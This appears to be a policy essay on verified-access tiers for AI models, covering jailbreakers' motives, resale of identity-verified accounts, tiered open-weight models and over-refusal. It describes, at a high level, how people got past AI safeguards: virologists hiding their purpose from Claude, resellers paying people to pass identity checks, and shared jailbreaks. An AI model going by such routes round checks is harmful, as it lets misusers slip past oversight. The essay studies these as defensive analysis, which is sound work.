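Careful applications and biosafety certificates don't stop research groups from sharing logins. The companies mainly guard against this by making sharing risky and looking for signs of it. OpenAI's 24-hour rule and its demand for a named supervisor give the institution a reason to check. In an account of its safeguards, Anthropic says it pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked credentials. It also manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers and looks at how well they protect their systems.

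These measures work better against stolen access than against access shared as a favour. A postdoctoral researcher who runs a question for a friend at another university breaks the rules, much like the patients who shared buprenorphine, but there is no stolen password to detect. Monitoring might detect the favour if the question falls well outside the researcher's stated project, but not if the friend works on something similar.

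The unfairness to scientists outside well-known institutions is harder to answer. The signs of trust that Feldman and colleagues suggest include a biosafety committee and federally funded research, which an American university will have but a small laboratory in a poor country may not. They would let an institution sponsor an outsider, and they argue that people with no affiliation seldom need to design proteins because they have no laboratory to test them in. That argument is fairly strong for design tools but weaker for chatbots, since Feldman and colleagues point out that many kinds of people have legitimate reasons to use them.

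Sponsorship also requires an institution to risk its own access for a stranger, with little to gain. Worse, under the scheme a refusal to sponsor someone counts as a sign that the person may be dangerous. An honest scientist would look suspicious for knowing nobody at a trusted university.

Carter and Butchello have a better reply, since looser checks for people who use a tool through an API would give more of these scientists access. They make fair access one of their two central principles and want platforms to apply clear, consistent criteria. The AI companies' record so far is mixed. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists around the world, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it was released the following month. Free or discounted access to the ordinary models does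 not help a virologist in Lagos if those models block the questions they need to ask.

The last objection is that a credential shows who someone is but very little about what they intend. Ivins is one example, if the FBI was right. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, describes a more recent one. Anthropic found requests to Claude coming through another company's platform for life scientists, whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. They had tried to hide the purpose of their work from Claude's safeguards. One scientist reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus.

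An institution could have vouched for these people truthfully. American intelligence agencies believe that several governments still run offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and a scientist in such a programme has a real job and an employer willing to vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues propose that developers refuse people and organisations on government sanctions lists, but this helps only when the government has already identified the laboratory. For everyone else, the developer has to rely on watching what users do once they have access. Anthropic seems to have caught the virologists that way, by noticing that they were hiding something, and their credentials played no part.

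## Who jailbreaks, and how much of it verified access could prevent

A pharmacologist who asks an honest question and gets a refusal has a reason to try a jailbreak. A verified tier that answered her would remove that reason. How much jailbreaking such a tier could prevent depends on how many jailbreakers are like her. In the best available survey, about half of jailbreakers wanted specific information, but a tier would probably satisfy only a small part of that group.

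### What ordinary users want

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, then surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether people had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. About a quarter (231 people) had tried, and half of those had tried more than once. Respondents could give more than one reason for trying.

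| Reason | People | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits | 129 | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 52% |
| Getting specific information | 120 | 52% |

This broad definition of jailbreaking includes both someone who politely rephrases a question and someone who spends an evening on an elaborate trick. Two people added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Both needed a chatbot with better judgement rather than a credential.

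About two-thirds of the 351 people in the survey who remembered a refusal had tried to get past one. Pushing back seems to be an ordinary response and not a sign of bad intentions.

The survey is much less informative about people with bad intentions. Grosse and Ebert did not list a harmful purpose among the possible reasons, and few people would have admitted to one. A fraudster could truthfully have chosen "to obtain desired information". The answers are also more than two years old. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what information people had wanted, which is the most serious gap for judging a verified tier.

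### People who do it for fun

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into breaking their rules. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The participants included researchers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

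Most of the jailbreakers did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one replied. Another would start with an idle question and get absorbed for an hour or two. Some treated it as a game in which the forbidden answer was the prize, and one had challenged friends and family to try it. Others wanted to warn people that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. A few did it for a living or hoped to, and many enjoyed the attention their results got online.

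Most of these people would gain little from a verified tier. Once a company unlocks an answer, getting it is no longer an achievement, and a player can move on to something still locked. Grosse and Ebert suggest an "experimental mode" with looser limits for cases where strict defence is unnecessary. This would suit the merely curious and would not require identity checks if the material was harmless. People who want recognition or a job might prefer a programme that pays for reports of jailbreaks, like the rewards Anthropic offered outside testers before it released Fable 5.

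The interviews show a range of motives but not how common each is. Inie and colleagues approached the people most active in public discussions and asked them to suggest others. They also defined the activity as non-malicious and acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal.

### Spies and criminals

The best evidence on malicious users comes from the companies that catch them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Their operators included suspected state spies, extortionists, spyware sellers, propagandists and political activists. Except in one case of illicit distillation, they misused Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Stronger safeguards may explain some of this, but Fable was available for less than three months of the period.

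These users would not have got what they wanted by applying honestly for verified access, but some of them could have passed a check of skill or experience. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties from two of the companies they had attacked. An espionage group included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that criminals use AI mainly to speed up routine tasks, such as translating messages to victims and debugging code. Many of these requests look ordinary, so an assistant may answer them without a jailbreak.

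In *AI-as-a-service*, Sandle (2026) reports that criminals increasingly share prompts, tools and access to AI instead of building their own models. A criminal may therefore use a jailbreak that someone else discovered, perhaps a hobbyist who published it for fun. A verified tier for professionals would do little to reduce the supply of such jailbreaks.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. The cases show that some users are malicious and persistent, but not what share of jailbreakers those users make up.

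### How many would lose their reason

A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

*share seeking information × share whose need a tier covers × share willing to verify*

The survey provides only the first, 52%. If a tier covered a third of the information people wanted, and half of those people were willing to verify, the result would be

*0.52 × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.09*

or about 9% of jailbreakers. In the survey, that is 20 of the 231 people. The one-third and the one-half are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

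| Share of needs a tier covers | 23% willing to verify | 50% willing | 80% willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| One-third | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Two-thirds | 8% | 17% | 28% |

The 23% is the share of people who completed the plain ID check in Lin and colleagues' experiment with film clips. It may be too low, because people might put up with more for an answer they needed at work. But some willing applicants won't get access, because they will fail the check or turn out to be ineligible.

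One-third is probably too high for current programmes. They cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, and most weekly ChatGPT users work in neither field. An adult mode for erotica would cover more people, but OpenAI has not launched one. The top row of the table is therefore more realistic for the general public than the middle row, and a tier would remove this reason for perhaps 1% to 4% of jailbreakers.

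The estimate could also be too low, because some of the people who chose "entertainment" may have wanted sexual or violent fiction, which an adult tier could provide. It could also be too high. The 231 people gave 370 reasons between them, which means many of those who wanted information also had another motive. They might verify, get their answer, and still try to jailbreak the chatbot for fun.

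The estimate also counts people, not attempts. If a few enthusiasts make most of the attempts, removing 9% of the people could reduce attempts by much less than 9%.

The figures would be very different for penetration testers. Most of their refused requests concern security, and their jobs give them a good reason to complete the paperwork. A tier could eliminate most jailbreaking by this group without visibly reducing the total. The surveys of people who bought diverted buprenorphine to treat themselves also suggest that legitimate access would prevent only some of the problem, since only a third had reported trouble getting the drug legitimately.

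### Attempts, danger and complaints

Supporters of verified access say it would relieve pressure on safeguards. They could mean that it would reduce the number of jailbreak attempts, the danger of those attempts, or the commercial pressure on a company to loosen its safeguards.

A tier should reduce the number of attempts, though by the estimate above the reduction would be modest.

Verified access would hardly affect the danger. A person who wants to build a weapon or rob a bank cannot get help by describing the project truthfully on an application form. If the check works, that person is denied access and keeps trying to jailbreak the assistant. If it fails, they no longer need a jailbreak, so harm rises while attempts fall, and a company that judged its tier only by counting jailbreaks would record a success.

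Commercial pressure to loosen safeguards may fall the most. Security firms and drug companies pay a lot for AI and complain when it refuses routine work. A tier lets an AI company make an exception for these customers instead of having to loosen the safeguards for everyone, including the people the safeguards are meant to stop. No one has measured this effect directly, but it requires only that a fairly small number of important customers get what they need.

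Verified access could also hurt the people left in the ordinary tier. Once the customers the company is most afraid to lose have verified access, they complain less about bad refusals. Students and freelancers may then wait longer for improvements.

Fewer harmless attempts would also help a company's investigators. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts are malicious, and that verified access eliminates 400 of the harmless ones. The malicious share rises from 1% to

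*10 ÷ 600 ≈ 1.7%*

An investigator reviewing 200 random attempts would then expect to find about 3.3 malicious ones instead of 2, so dangerous people would be easier to find, though no less dangerous.

The earlier estimate suggests that verified access would eliminate far fewer than 400 attempts. If 9% of the harmless attempts disappeared, the malicious share would rise only to 1.1%. The company would also need to monitor the newly verified users, which would take up some of the time it had saved.

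### Verified accounts for sale

Making an account more useful also makes it more valuable to thieves. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reports that hackers are increasingly buying and reselling stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Axios that the practice goes back to late 2022, long before AI companies offered verified tiers.

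Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts of 70% to 90% on resold access. One reseller had nearly 900 active users. One victim, a software architect, received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and another organisation received a bill for nearly $1 million. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security, but he bases part of his account on data stolen from 5,871 infected machines, which included thousands of login records that still worked.

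A thief with one of these records can use an account without logging in, so a hardware key that protects the login does not always protect the account. Anthropic says a thief can also sell stolen access, run attacks at the owner's expense, or make an attack look like the owner's work. One activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only other people's access keys. Anthropic's decision to stop accepting such keys for Defense Access from 15 December directly addresses this problem.

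Some people rent out or sell their own identity. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that grew because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Resellers called transfer stations pass Chinese customers' requests to Claude through accounts registered elsewhere, sometimes for a tenth of the official price. They get accounts in bulk from suppliers, who found ways to pass each new check as Anthropic added phone, payment and finally identity verification. Qian reports that suppliers recruit real people in poorer countries to pass the identity checks, though this part rests on informal conversations and desk research.

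Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for identification in a few situations, including when people want to use certain capabilities. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, recounts a viral story in which a Chinese seller claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra to pay villagers to pass Claude's identity check. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, but the Hong Kong news site HK01 found accounts in Indonesians' names on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350). The price varied with the subscription plan, so the identity check may account for only part of it.

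*Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals sell complete invented identities, said to be good enough to pass identity checks, from $200. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a broader trade in identity-verified accounts for many kinds of online service.

Most of the transfer stations' customers seem to have ordinary reasons for wanting Claude. Qian lists students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Their demand is enough to support professional resellers, and a dangerous person can use the same resellers. Anthropic then sees only the reseller's account, and if it bans that account, the reseller can switch to another. A tier that excludes many honest people for reasons such as nationality therefore makes its own checks easier to get around.

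The effect on the earlier cost model could be severe. A tier that admitted 60% of legitimate requesters and 5% of malicious ones had a net benefit of +494. If half of the malicious requesters could simply buy their way in, the result would be

*594 − (0.5 × 2,000) = −406*

and the company would have done better to refuse everyone.

However, this evidence is almost entirely about ordinary accounts, which people buy to save money or get around a regional ban. It does not show that anyone is selling access to Mythos or Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access take applications only from organisations, so a stranger could not get in with an identity alone, real or invented. Kirk notes that Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks, which suggests stronger login requirements help.

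Anthropic reports that some criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Curious outsiders did reach Mythos Preview, using a contractor's access.

These findings support stronger protection for riskier tiers. An identity check alone may be adequate for adult fiction, where an occasional rented account does limited harm. It is too weak for a tier that could help with serious attacks if a user can pay a stranger a few hundred dollars to pass the check for them.

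### Moving to open-weight models

A person who fails or declines a check can use another company's model, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

No one seems to have published a count of how many people have done this because of an identity check, but there are individual complaints. One commenter outside the United States, replying to bathory's forum thread *Identity verification on Claude*, called the check "incredibly off-putting" and thought it was enough to make them stop using Claude. The commenter also argued that restrictions on American models had already created a viable international market for AI models. This is one person's opinion, and people who threaten to leave a service often stay.

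The Chinese resale market is some evidence that Chinese open-weight models are imperfect substitutes for Claude. Customers could use Qwen or GLM without breaking any regional rules. Many still pay a reseller for Claude, even though the reseller can read everything they type and may secretly give them a worse model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Gemini scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one. Customers would be unlikely to take these risks if they considered the open-weight models just as good.

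These customers mostly want help with programming, so the quality of the answer matters a great deal to them. Someone who wants a forbidden answer may prefer a worse model that provides it over a better one that refuses. That person has no easy equivalent of the VPNs that adults used to get back to a blocked pornography site.

The risk of driving people away depends on what the tier replaces. If a company used to refuse a request and now answers it for verified users, nobody has a new reason to leave, because people who can't verify get the same refusal as before. But requiring identification for a request the company used to answer for anyone gives everyone who dislikes the check a reason to go elsewhere. The forum complaint was about this second kind of check.

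The company would record fewer jailbreak attempts whether frustrated users got verified access or moved to an open-weight model. Both would look like an improvement to the company, but nobody could monitor the users who moved or ban them for misuse.

### Locking abilities inside an open-weight model

A developer might reduce this problem by building access tiers into the open-weight model itself. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes *tiered language models*, in which everyone can download the whole model but some abilities work only with a secret key.

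The key is a list of swaps between groups of parameters in different layers of the model, affecting about 5% of all parameters. The model runs in its public arrangement unless someone applies the key, which rearranges the same parameters into a second model.

Rearranging a finished model would normally ruin it, so the developer has to train for both arrangements from the start:

1. The developer trains both arrangements on public text. Only the keyed arrangement can change the swappable parameters, so the public one learns not to depend on them much.
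2. The developer then trains the keyed arrangement on the restricted material. This changes only the swappable parameters, and a penalty applies if the public model's answers change too.

The second step minimises

*error on restricted material + β × change in the public model's answers*

where β sets how strongly the training protects the public model.

El Feghali and colleagues tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as Spanish and 400 invented biographies. The keyed version of the smaller model recalled all 400 biographies perfectly, and the public version recalled none. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version did not improve at it.

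In tests, an attacker who trained the public model on half of the biographies recovered none of the other half. An attacker who knew 90% of the key still recovered almost nothing. The method can add as little as 5% to the computation needed for the main training. It also works with several keys, so a developer could create a hierarchy of tiers in a single download.

These results are promising for an early design, but the models are tiny by current standards, and facts about invented people are easier to isolate than an understanding of virology. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof of security and tested only a few kinds of attack. The restricted training also leaves traces that partly reveal which parameters the key moves, though not how it rearranges them.

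The lock protects what the developer taught the keyed version, but it does not stop someone from teaching the public version the same thing. In the biography test, the public version learned the half it was shown as easily as an ordinary model did. Someone with good virology texts and enough computing power could try this with a real model.

Leaked keys are another serious problem. The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would be about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. If one authorised user published it, anyone who had downloaded the model could unlock it permanently. An AI company can close a stolen account, but it can't disable a leaked key for copies people have already downloaded. Tiered models therefore seem better suited to private data or moderately sensitive knowledge than to anything that could cause a catastrophe.

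The method would also depend on developers choosing to use it. A locked model gives no protection if a comparable unlocked one is available.

### Fewer wrong refusals for everyone

A company can also remove people's reasons to jailbreak by refusing fewer harmless requests. In the estimate above, half of the people whose needs a tier covered were unwilling to verify. A better safeguard would help these people too, because it wouldn't require verification. If it correctly allowed half of the requests that the tier would have covered, it would remove the reason to jailbreak for the same share of jailbreakers, 9%.

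It could also help people whom no tier is designed for, such as the survey respondent with the gory scene. Suppose better safeguards answered a third of everything that information-seekers had wanted:

*0.52 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17*

Before rounding, this is twice the central estimate for verified access. The one-third is also an assumption, but it is not obviously too high, since Anthropic cut biology-related blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in two months.

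Better partial answers might also reduce jailbreaking. Besides the study of user reactions described earlier, Zheng and colleagues examined how nine leading models responded to risky-sounding requests. The models mostly refused, with or without an explanation, and seldom gave partial answers unprompted. Six reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, also undervalued partial answers. Those results are from 2025, and OpenAI has since trained its models to give more partial answers, so some of this improvement has probably already happened. Zheng and colleagues measured how people felt about an answer but not whether they then tried to jailbreak the model.

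If the company reduces refusals simply by being less strict, more harmful requests will get through. Reducing refusals also does not help a virologist whose request is still dangerous after a careful reading, so some need for verification would remain. For the general public, though, fixing wrong refusals will probably prevent more jailbreaking than verified access would.

### How to find out

A company with a verified tier could test these guesses by recruiting accounts that had just received a refusal of any kind into a randomised trial with three groups. The first group would keep the existing safeguards. The second would keep them and also be offered verified access wherever a tier covered the request. The third would get no offer but would have a classifier retrained to block fewer harmless requests. The trial should leave out the most dangerous material, since no measurement justifies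 giving a random group easier access to it.

Over the next three months, the company would count attempts to get around refusals and have reviewers who don't know which group an account is in grade how harmful each attempt was. It should compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the offer. People who choose to verify are probably more honest and patient than those who don't, so comparing verified users with everyone else would make the tier look better than it is.

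Suppose that a quarter of the first group tried a jailbreak, and that offering verification reduced this by 9%, to just under 23%. The company would need about 5,600 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is a small trial for any major assistant. It could also follow up by asking people who had stopped using the assistant whether they had moved to another model.

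Even a much larger trial would probably contain too few malicious users to show whether the tier had let them in. To measure that, the company could hire investigators to try to buy or rent verified accounts, as the Federal Trade Commission sent children to try to buy violent games. The investigators would record how often they succeeded, how long the access lasted and what it cost. If a verified account for serious security work cost $300, the company would know that its check was too weak, regardless of whether jailbreaks had fallen.
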